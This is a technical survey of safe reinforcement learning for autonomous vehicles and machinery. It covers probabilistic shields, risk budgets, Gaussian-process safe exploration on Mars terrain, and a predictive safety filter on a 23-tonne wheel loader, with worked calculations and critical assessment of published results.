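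The estimated risks approach the true ones from below, so stopping too early makes the corridor look safer than it is. After three rounds, the estimated risk of moving right from cell 2 is 0.01. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 would allow that move, although its true risk is 0.0122. Sound versions of value iteration avoid this error by also calculating an upper bound on the risk.

The computer calculates the risks once, before training, and the shield looks them up. A pre-shield masks the forbidden actions, so the agent can choose only from the rest. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, such as braking. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the replacements can bias what the agent learns. Predictive safety filters do a similar job for continuous commands, such as steering angles. Route planners can also mask blocked corridors.

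### Results with lava and an adversary

On the slippery tiles, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and agents without a shield, running each setting five times. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations.

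The unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A route with a 5 per cent chance of lava still has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a high reward is weak evidence of safety.

In the adversary task, each step also carried a penalty of 0.01, and the shield had a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the number of times the adversary caught it rose steadily.

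The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield's model was a game in which the adversary could make any legal move and always made the worst one for the agent. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the route, but the shield also blocks actions that are dangerous only if the adversary leaves it.

These are fair comparisons, but they cover few runs on small grids. The software also generated the hazard model from the same grid in which the agent trained, so the model was guaranteed to be correct. The results therefore show how well a shield works in the most favourable case, when its model is right.

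Pranger and Könighofer's software is also limited to small problems because it has to list every state individually. A model of one kilometre of haul road in one-metre steps, with 40 speeds and 200 possible gaps to the next vehicle, already has 8 million states.

### How small risks add up

The lava shields allowed some violations because a threshold limits the risk of one action, calculated as if every later action were as safe as possible. An agent seeking reward can instead take a little extra risk at every step, and these risks accumulate, as they did over the truck's shift. An extra risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps gives about a 63 per cent chance of harm over the whole run. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.00005 per step.

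The same thing happens in the corridor. Suppose cell 2 contains a coin that reappears after every visit, so the agent keeps moving left from cell 3 and right from cell 2. A shield with a threshold of 0.02 permits both moves. If a, b and c are this agent's chances of ending in lava from cells 3, 2 and 1, then

a = 0.9b, b = 0.9a + 0.1c, c = 0.9b + 0.1

The solution is b = 0.10 and a = 0.09. An agent that starts in cell 3 and takes only actions the shield permits has a 9 per cent chance of ending in lava, 4.5 times the threshold.

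Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces its threshold. When the threshold is positive, the shield keeps the risk of each action within it, but the risk of the whole run can exceed it. In the adversary task, the threshold is zero, and the shield enforces it for each action and for the whole run, provided that the agent starts somewhere it can stay safe.

An agent's risk under a shield can far exceed the shield's limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a shield that limits how much risk each action may add. In a power-management task, an unshielded agent had a 47.9 per cent chance of reaching a bad state. With the limit set at 1 per cent, the shield still allowed everything the agent did, so that chance did not change.

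A shield can also miss risk that lies too far ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but could end in an unsafe state. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no runs were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

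Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can keep every policy within a risk limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends a truck to ramp A or ramp B. On either ramp, it can drive carefully without risk or drive recklessly and be certain to crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that is reckless on only one ramp meets the limit, but one that is reckless on both always crashes. When the truck is on A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on B. It must therefore either permit recklessness on both ramps, which is unsafe, or block it on at least one, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

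A shield that uses the history of the run can still permit many more actions than one that forbids all avoidable risk. In a slippery corridor with a pit and a risk limit of 10 per cent, the strict shield permitted only 2 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's actions, while a history-based shield permitted 20 per cent and kept the risk at the limit.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Like Sootla and colleagues, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a remaining budget to the state, but theirs is a probability, q, of harm that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget q′ to every state it might reach next. The shield accepts the choice if

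Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q′(s′) ≤ q, and q′(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every next state s′

The first condition prevents the agent from assigning more risk than it has left. The second ensures that each next state has enough budget for the safest policy available there, so the agent always has a permitted choice.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 of the corridor with a budget of 0.02 and moves left towards the coin. One time in ten it slips to the exit, where it needs no budget, so it can assign 0.02/0.9 = 0.0222 to cell 2. To move back right, it has to reserve 0.111 for a slip into cell 1. That leaves (0.0222 − 0.1 × 0.111)/0.9 = 0.0124 for its return to cell 3.

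After a second round trip, only 0.0029 is left, and moving left again would need 0.011. Because the condition applies to the average of the agent's choices, the agent can go left up to 18 per cent of the time but must otherwise head for the exit. Two round trips followed by the safest possible moves carry a 1.9 per cent chance of ending in lava, compared with 9 per cent for the agent that never stops collecting coins.

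Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy within this shield stays within the limit over the whole run, both during and after training. This holds because the expected budget never rises and an unsafe state requires a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. They also prove that, if the values V are exact, the best policy within the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit.

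This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent supplies the missing information. Before the coin toss, the truck must divide its budget of 0.5 between the two ramps. It can assign 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

In simulated tasks with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned more slowly than an agent without a limit, especially where the safe route was a long detour around lava. CPO and a Lagrangian method also learned to meet the limits but earned less reward. The comparison favours the shielded agent, though, because only the shield had the exact hazard probabilities from the start.

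### When the hazard model is unknown

The main objection to shields is that nobody has exact probabilities for a real haul road, and small errors in them produce larger errors in the calculated risk. If the corridor floor is wetter than the model assumes and the agent slips one time in five instead of one in ten, the true risk of moving right from cell 2 is 5.9 per cent, almost five times the 1.2 per cent in the table. From cell 3, the true risk is nearly ten times the calculated risk.

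One solution is a robust shield, which estimates the probabilities from data and assumes the worst values within a confidence interval. If the agent slips 10 times in 100 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slip probability runs from about 5 to 18 per cent. The shield uses the upper end and calculates the risk in cell 2 as 4.4 per cent. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 trials, the interval is much narrower and the calculated risk falls to 1.4 per cent.

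Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) combine such intervals with the risk budget in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, the whole run also meets its limit in the real environment. In their experiments, shields that used simple estimates instead of intervals often broke the limit when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward until they had more data. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit.

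The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments, which measured safety on only 15 runs at a time. A policy that fails on 1 per cent of runs would have an 86 per cent chance of completing 15 runs without a failure. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, and the experiments took up to 20,000 samples of each state-action pair from a simulator. For a grid with 900 cells and four actions, that would be 72 million samples. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its intervals from a fixed set of existing data, so it needs no new exploration. However, the intervals remain wide for state-action pairs that the data rarely cover.

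Brorholt and colleagues learn the probabilities while the agent explores. Their method starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts the transitions that occur during training and recalculates the shield every 1,000 runs. In most of their five simulated tasks, this led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the exact probabilities.

The results were most striking in a task where the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows averages for the final policies over 100 repetitions.

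| Shield | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, standard intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned, intervals with a statistical guarantee | −2.56 | 0% |

The method gives up a good deal of safety to get these results. For the first 1,000 runs, the shield has no data, rates almost every action as too risky and mostly falls back on whichever actions look least bad. Throughout training, the agent also takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, which the shield does not check. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent stopped exploring once it had one acceptable route, and in two tasks it missed better ones.

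The standard intervals carry no statistical guarantee for finite data, and the final policy can exceed the shield's threshold. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task with a threshold of 5 per cent, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe. Assuming the worst case made the problem worse in this task because the agent had plenty of data on the first passable route it found. That route therefore looked safer than less familiar ones, and the shield kept the agent on it even when a safer route might have existed.

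In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) keep the shield on during exploration. They start from a small set of states in which the agent can already stay safe with high probability, and enlarge it as data accumulate. The method therefore requires a safe starting region to be known in advance, and it assumes that the transition probabilities have a particular linear form. Methods for exploring unknown terrain often do something similar with Gaussian processes, which estimate the danger at places near those already visited.

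Their test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. They combined the shield with two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, and ran each version 30 times. With either algorithm, the shield raised the number of runs without unsafe steps from 9 to 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA, probably because the car has to build up speed near the edge of the safe region.

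Thirty runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. The formal guarantee requires new, independent data to certify each enlargement of the safe region. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies if the same data are used both to propose an enlargement and to approve it.

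## Exploring terrain whose dangers are unknown

A shield can block a dangerous action only if its model already includes where the danger is. A vehicle on unmapped ground has no such model and must find the steep places without driving onto them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proposed an algorithm for this problem, SafeMDP, and tested it on a simulated Mars rover using real terrain data. SafeMDP kept the rover inside a set of places it had classified as safe and enlarged that set as measurements came in.

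### The rover and its map

The test used a height map of Mars from HiRISE, a camera orbiting the planet. The map covered 120 by 70 metres at a resolution of one metre, and the rover could move one square up, down, left or right at a time. Turchetta and colleagues modelled the vehicle on the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. On anything steeper, it fails and may be damaged. Because signals from Earth arrive late, it can drive 20 metres before it gets new instructions.

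SafeMDP used a stricter limit of 25°, so a move was safe if the next square was at most 0.47 metres higher. The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner of the map and a crater it could not leave in another. The algorithm did not have the heights in advance.

This rule counts every descent as safe, however steep. A loaded haul truck would need a downhill limit as well.

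### How measurements enlarge the safe set

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measurements at some places to estimate a quantity everywhere. For each place s, it gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which measures the estimate's uncertainty. It assumes that nearby places have similar values, so σ is small near a measurement and grows with distance.

Let h be the lowest acceptable safety value. A place passes the safety test if

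μ(s) − √β · σ(s) ≥ h

The multiplier √β sets the level of caution. SafeMDP starts from a small set of places already known to be safe and then repeats four steps:

1. It applies the safety test to every place.
2. Of the places that pass, it keeps those that the rover can reach in one move from the current safe set, and from which it can return to that set without crossing a place that fails.
3. It looks for "expanders", safe places where a favourable measurement could bring a new place into the set, and picks the most uncertain one.
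4. The rover drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement, which updates the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or when the uncertainty at all of them is small enough.

### One measurement worked by hand

In a simple example, three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row, and the safety value is 25 minus the slope in degrees, with a threshold of 0. Before any measurement, the model predicts a slope of 23° in each square with a standard deviation of 4°, so the safety value has μ = 2 and σ = 4. Square A is in the initial safe set. With √β = 1.41, the value used in the rover test, the lower bound for B is 2 − 1.41 × 4 = −3.7. This is below the threshold, so B is excluded.

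The rover now measures a slope of 20° at A, which is a safety value of 5, with a measurement error of about 1°. Suppose the slopes of neighbouring squares have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance between A and B is then 0.9 × 4² = 14.4, and the variance of the reading is 4² + 1² = 17. The new values for B are

μ(B) = 2 + (14.4 / 17) × (5 − 2) = 4.54

σ(B)² = 16 − 14.4² / 17 = 3.80, so σ(B) = 1.95

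B's lower bound rises to 4.54 − 1.41 × 1.95 = 1.8, so B joins the safe set if the rover can also get back from it. Square C is further away and has a correlation of only 0.66 with A. Its lower bound rises to about −0.5, so it stays excluded until the rover has measured B.

A reading of 24° at A would have reduced the uncertainty about B by the same amount, but the lower bound would have been −1.6, so B would have remained excluded.

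Under the model, after the 20° reading, B has about a 1 per cent chance of being steeper than 25° and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being steeper than 30°. Much of the protection therefore comes from the gap between the working limit and the physical limit.

### Getting back out

A move can satisfy the slope limit and still trap the rover, because a crater wall that is easy to descend may be too steep to climb. SafeMDP therefore requires a safe way back. To check the value of each part of the algorithm, Turchetta and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler strategies, each of which ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

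| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe action, and over 80% of the safely reachable area explored |
| No search for expanders | No unsafe action, but only a small part of that area explored |
| No requirement to return | Soon stuck, with no safe path to the next target |
| No slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

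The comparison clearly shows that the rover needs both the slope limit and a way back, but it covers only one small area. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to make the rover both safe and effective at one-metre resolution. An operator on new ground could not repeat that tuning, because checking whether a setting is safe requires the true map.

### What the proof assumes, and a mine bench

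Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never makes an unsafe move. They also prove that it finds everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof requires an initial set that is safe and in which the rover can travel between any two places. The safety value must vary smoothly, with a known bound on its roughness. Measurement errors must average zero and stay within a known range, and each move must take the rover exactly where the model predicts.

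A mine bench is a flat step cut into the wall of an open pit, ending at a crest where the rock face drops to the next bench. Blasting leaves rubble and a new crest, which violates the smoothness assumption. If the true correlation between squares A and B is 0.5 instead of 0.9, a correct calculation gives B a lower bound of −1.5 and excludes it, but a model that still uses 0.9 lets the vehicle enter B. The crest is a worse problem because the bench can be flat right up to the edge, so measurements taken on the way there give no warning.

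Rain reduces the slope a truck can safely climb, so the safety threshold becomes wrong everywhere, including in the initial safe set. A truck that slides also doesn't end up where the model predicts. Water hides the depth of potholes, so the measurement errors no longer average zero and all make the ground look better than it is.

The initial set is the easiest of these assumptions to restore, because a surveyor can inspect a stretch of road after each blast or storm. Smoothness is harder to restore, because the mine's operators would have to mark crests and rubble as fixed obstacles instead of leaving the vehicle to discover them.

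The proof also assumes that the ground does not change. In the version of SafeMDP that it covers, the algorithm keeps the tightest bounds it has calculated for each place, so the safe set can never shrink. After a blast, the algorithm would still treat destroyed ground as safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* drops this assumption and uses a Gaussian process over space and time. In such a model, a measurement loses influence as it ages, and a place can drop out of the safe set until the vehicle measures nearby again. This suits gradual changes such as erosion, but after a blast the mine would have to discard the old measurements at once.

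### The price of caution

The multiplier √β controls the trade-off between caution and learning. In the worked example, a multiplier of 3 would give B a lower bound of −1.3 after the first measurement. Repeated measurements of A would not be enough to admit B, because even if the rover knew that the slope of A was exactly 20°, the lower bound for B would be −0.5. Exploration in that direction would end, although B is very probably safe. Too much caution can therefore limit how far the rover ever gets, as well as how quickly it learns.

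The proof requires far more caution than this. Its formula is

β = 2R + 300 γ log³(t / δ)

R is the bound on roughness, t is the number of measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide. With δ = 0.05 and t = 525, the multiplier √β is at least 488 if γ is at least 1, but the rover test used 1.41. At that setting, a place that only just passes the safety test has about an 8 per cent chance of being steeper than 25°, according to the model. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they aimed for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run. The theorem therefore does not cover the good result on Mars terrain, which is experimental evidence.

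Caution also reduces reward, because SafeMDP maps the ground without trying to collect any. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) tested it on a task with rewards, set on a 40-by-30 grid of Mars terrain. It took no unsafe actions but earned only 34 per cent as much as an agent that knew all the hazards and rewards. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set and then collects reward within it. It can stop expanding early if the best policy it can find already stays inside the set.

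### Cheaper safety bounds

Gaussian processes are slow with large amounts of data. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. With high probability, the error of this average is at most

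Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as nearby measurements accumulate

The designer must know L, the fastest rate at which the safety value can change with distance. Each new measurement changes only the running totals of nearby squares, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data there is.

Murali and colleagues compared their method with SNO-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid of Mars terrain. The slope limit was 29°, one-sixth of the grid was unsafe, and the rewards were random.

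| | Weighted average | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The time saving is convincing, but the claim that the method finds nearly three times as many safe states is not, because Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified safe states on a grid of only 1,600 squares. A difference of one violation on one map is also weak evidence that the method is safer.

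Needing to know L would be a serious obstacle in a mine. The Mars test used the tangent of the slope and set L to 0.08 per square, which implies at least seven squares between flat ground and a 29° slope. Where a flat bench ends in a 70° face, the tangent can rise by 2.7 within one square. An L that large makes the error bound so wide that even flat ground fails the safety test, but with a smaller L the method could certify a square beyond the crest as safe.

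Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than the Gaussian process. That trade-off suits a rover with a weak computer. For a truck that has to drive to take each measurement, ten seconds of computing may be preferable to the extra driving.

### Keeping a recovery controller ready

A machine's response to its controls may be unknown even when the ground is familiar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this case with a simple backup controller. The designer supplies the controller and a region in which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A Gaussian process learns how the machine moves.

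Before each action, the algorithm predicts what would happen if the machine took that action and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. The prediction at each step is a region that should contain the machine's true state with high probability. If every region avoids the hazards and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately. SafeMDP's requirement that the machine have a way back is the same, but it applies to a map instead of motion.

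All the tests were in simulation. The table shows four of the ten tasks, with the average return over five runs and, in brackets, the probability of staying safe at the end of training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit only the average cost.

| Task | With recovery | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
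| Drive an underpowered car up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop without falling | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The recovery method was safe in all ten tasks by the end of training, but the amount of reward it gave up varied widely. It had the highest return in the car task and lost most of the available return in the moving-cart task. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because the other two algorithms had no backup controller.

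With the hopping robot, the backup controller intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the machine, and the return of 1,000 was only the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its safe region.

The method also violated safety limits early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty reliably. This is the most dangerous period for a real machine, so an engineer would need to collect data under the backup controller alone before letting the agent act.

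### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent depart from this prior policy as long as

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy < limit

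The pessimistic estimate adds a margin for uncertainty about the machine. This margin shrinks only where the agent has learned something. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12 and the expected further cost is 9. With a margin of 6, the total is 27, which exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over. When more data have reduced the margin to 2, the total is 23 and the agent may try the action.

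The agent practises risky behaviour only inside a learned model of the machine. In this model, an episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the future reward under that policy. This gives it an incentive to find safe behaviour with a higher reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states speeds up learning.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode keeps expected cost within the limit, as in a CMDP. This guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's, which covers every move. The proof also assumes that the prior policy is safe under every plausible model of the machine, and that from any state it incurs no more cost than the best permitted policy would. A policy trained for dry roads would not meet that condition on wet ones.

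In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) take a stricter approach and train the agent only on experience from a policy that they assume never leaves the safe states. Because the agent has no experience of unsafe states, the method keeps the learned policy close to the original one. They concede that in practice a small probability of visiting unsafe states remains.

### Testing a policy on many plausible models

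*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the penalty for uncertainty with a set of different models that are all consistent with the data. A policy may run on the real machine only if its expected cost stays within a tightened limit under every model. As data accumulate, the models' predictions converge and the agent can use policies it previously had to reject. The method also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states, until no safe policy can do so.

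In simulation, the method used 30 models to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Its final returns were between −196 and −185 for the pendulum, depending on how it sampled the models, and about −275 for the cart. It stayed within the limits except for small violations on the cart with one way of sampling. When the constraint applied only to the average prediction, the agent broke the limit in both tasks.

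Both this method and SOOPER have also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled that policy's reward, while meeting the cost limit throughout learning in all five runs. The sampling method started with 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. It improved on that driving over 75 episodes in each of three runs and stayed within its limit.

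These are the strongest results here because the exploration took place on a real machine. But the sampling method's guarantees do not fully apply to the car, where it used five neural networks. The proof covers Gaussian processes and a number of models that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions and deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. The experiments also returned the car to a starting position after each episode. A haul truck cannot learn from light contact with other vehicles, and nobody can reset it after it goes over a crest.

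## A 23-tonne wheel loader with a safety filter

A 23-tonne wheel loader cannot learn through collisions, as the remote-controlled race car did. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, therefore trained the controllers for a Caterpillar 966 in simulation. They then tested the controllers on the real machine with a predictive safety filter, which changes a proposed command only as much as needed to ensure that the loader can continue safely. The tests took place under construction-site conditions, not in a mine, but loaders in both places carry material between stockpiles and hoppers.

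The loader has a front and a rear body that meet at a steering joint. The rear does not follow exactly the same path as the front, so the filter has to keep both clear of obstacles. The loader's only sensors are a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and an inertial unit that measures its motion. None of them measures the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures, so an accurate physical model is hard to build.

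### From recorded data to a working policy

Roullier and colleagues recorded the machine's commands and responses 100 times a second, over a long period and on different types of ground. They then trained a neural network to predict how speed and steering would change next. The network uses 20 past measurements and commands, which partly makes up for the missing sensors because a gear change, for example, shows up in how the speed has been responding.

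This network became the training environment for a learned speed controller, which turns a desired speed into gear, engine and brake commands. Its reward penalized speed errors and also abrupt or back-and-forth commands, which can damage the transmission. An ordinary controller handled the steering. The learned controller then ran on the real loader at 100 Hz without further training.

The table compares it with three conventional PID controllers on the real machine over a production cycle. The speed error is a root mean square, and the last column measures how much the engine command moved up and down.

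| Speed controller | Speed error (m/s) | Variation in engine command (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.511 | 0.111 |
| PID, tuned for smoothness | 0.709 | 0.035 |
| PID, tuned on the machine | 0.569 | 0.258 |
| PID, tuned in the simulator | 0.592 | 0.710 |

The learned controller was only 10 per cent more accurate than the best PID controller, a difference that could easily vary from one cycle to the next. Its clearer advantage is that its engine command varied less than half as much.

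A second learned policy steers the loader along a planned path. Four times a second, it compares the machine's position with the next 15 points on the path, which cover 3.75 seconds, and chooses a speed and a steering angle. Its training did not account for obstacles. When the policy drove the real loader without the filter, the loader strayed from three test paths by at most 0.87, 1.54 and 1.91 metres. The 1.54-metre error occurred on a slope, where the speed controller drove slightly faster than commanded and the loader overshot the point where it should have changed direction.

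Such transfer is still rare on conventional construction machines, according to *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025). A policy can also perform much worse on a real machine than in simulation. Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, trained a policy that picked up boulders in 94 per cent of simulated attempts but in only 70 per cent of 40 attempts on a real 12-tonne excavator. A human operator succeeded in 83 per cent. Most of the policy's failures on the real machine occurred because the sensors lost sight of the rock or detected only part of it.

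### What the filter solves four times a second

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* as a way to make any learning algorithm safe without changing the algorithm. The filter looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to the algorithm's command and ends somewhere safe. If it finds one that starts with that exact command, it lets the command through unchanged.

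For the loader, a command r consists of a speed and a steering angle. Let x be the predicted state, g the model that predicts it, and H = 15 the number of steps in the plan. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

minimize the difference between the plan r₀, …, r₁₄ and the policy's own plan, subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = g(xᵢ, rᵢ)
- speeds, steering angles and commands within their limits
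- clearance ≥ 0 between each body and each obstacle, at every step
- x₁₅ in the terminal safe set, where the loader has room to stop

The filter sends only r₀ to the speed controller and stores the rest as a backup plan. A quarter of a second later, it solves the problem again from the newly measured state.

To calculate clearance, the filter draws a circle around each body and each obstacle:

clearance = distance between the centres − the two radii − μ

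The margin μ allows for mismatch between g and the real loader.

The neural network from the training stage would be too slow to use as g. However, the filter only has to predict how the loader and its speed controller behave together, which is much simpler than the behaviour of the engine and gearbox. Roullier and colleagues model the speed v and acceleration a as

rate of change of a = −2ξωa − ω²(v − commanded speed)

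This is the equation of a damped spring that pulls the speed towards the command. The constant ω = 1.7435 per second sets how quickly the loader responds. The damping ξ = 1.2261 is above 1, so the speed settles without oscillating. A similar equation describes the steering.

### How much room the loader needs to stop

The filter's safe fallback is to command zero speed and hold the last steering angle of the plan. The spring equation gives the distance this takes. Adding up both sides from the moment of the command until the loader is at rest, when v and a are both zero, gives

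ω² × distance = 2ξωv + a

Roullier and colleagues use this to set an upper bound on the movement along the path:

D = |2ξωv + a| / ω² + t|v|

The second term, with t = 0.25 seconds, allows for one control period of delay. It also covers the extra movement that can occur if the loader changes direction while stopping. At 2 metres per second with no acceleration,

D = (2 × 1.2261 × 1.7435 × 2) / 1.7435² + 0.25 × 2 = 2.81 + 0.50 = 3.31 metres

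If the loader is still gaining speed at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 0.33 metres.

The bodies can also swing around the steering joint while the loader stops. To cover the worst case, the filter adds 2L sin γ to the required clearance, where L is the distance from the joint to the rear axle and γ is the largest steering angle. If L were 1.8 metres and γ were 35°, this would add about 2.1 metres. A plan that ended at 2 metres per second would need about 5.4 metres of clearance at its last step.

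The formula for D should not be applied to faster machines, because D grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance at a fixed deceleration grows with the square of speed. At 40 km/h, the formula gives 18 metres, but the haul truck in the earlier example needed 41 metres on a dry road. Stopping in 18 metres would require a peak deceleration of more than 6 metres per second squared, which is unrealistic for a heavy vehicle on loose ground.

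### Why a safe plan always exists

If the filter fails to find a new plan, it uses the stored one. Roullier and colleagues prove by induction that the loader always has a safe plan. They define a safe plan as a list of at most 15 commands, followed by the stop command, that keeps every predicted clearance at or above zero.

1. The loader starts in the terminal safe set, so stopping immediately is a safe plan.
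2. Suppose a safe plan exists at one step. If the filter finds a new plan at the next step, that plan ends in the terminal safe set, where the loader has room to stop. It is therefore safe and replaces the old one.
3. If the filter finds no new plan, the loader carries out the next command of the stored plan. The remaining commands, followed by the stop, are still a safe plan.

If the filter found a plan and then failed at every later step, the loader would follow that plan's 14 remaining commands for three and a half seconds and then stop.

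Wabersich and Zeilinger's original filter has a similar backup. When it cannot find a full-length plan, it looks for one that is a step shorter, and the rest of the previous plan always provides one. To allow for an uncertain model, the filter tightens the limits more at later steps of the plan, because prediction errors accumulate. On a simulated pendulum, the limits were 2 per cent tighter at the first predicted step and 38 per cent tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. If the model's errors stay within a small enough bound with a given probability, the system stays safe at all times with at least that probability.

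The pendulum agent explored with the filter on and learned to swing up in eight attempts without breaking its limits. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The loader's policies explored only in simulation, without a filter, so the tests on the machine show how the filter protects a policy after training, but not during it.

### Avoiding jerky corrections

A filter that compares only the first command with the policy's proposal can make a machine jerk back and forth, which is called chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that such a filter lets the machine come very close to a limit before making a large correction. The policy then heads for the limit again, and the cycle repeats. The rapid changes can also make the model less accurate and so weaken the safety guarantee. The paper's remedy is to compare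 all the commands over a longer period, so that the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. On a real Crazyflie drone, a ten-step comparison reduced the swings near a boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

This approach has a drawback for a loader. After going around an obstacle, the machine can follow the policy's original commands closely while driving parallel to the path it should be on. Roullier and colleagues therefore also compare positions, headings and speeds:

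cost = Σ [τ × (difference in commands)² + (1 − τ) × (difference in state)²]

The weight τ is close to 1 while the loader is near its intended path and falls towards 0 as the loader moves away to avoid an obstacle. The filter then prioritises returning to the path.

They compared all three versions on one long simulated route with several obstacles.

| | First command only | All commands | Commands and state |
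|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tracking error (m) | 1.65, before getting stuck | 3.60 | 1.49 |
| Smallest clearance (m) | 0.17 | 1.59 | 1.08 |
| Time to finish (s) | Did not finish | 177.3 | 137.3 |

The first version began to chatter at the first obstacle and never got past it. It hit nothing, so a safety record alone would not have revealed the problem. The third version was the fastest and most accurate, partly because it passed closer to the obstacles. Roullier and colleagues tuned the filters on a different route, which makes the comparison fairer, but one test route is not enough to establish how reliable the ranking is.

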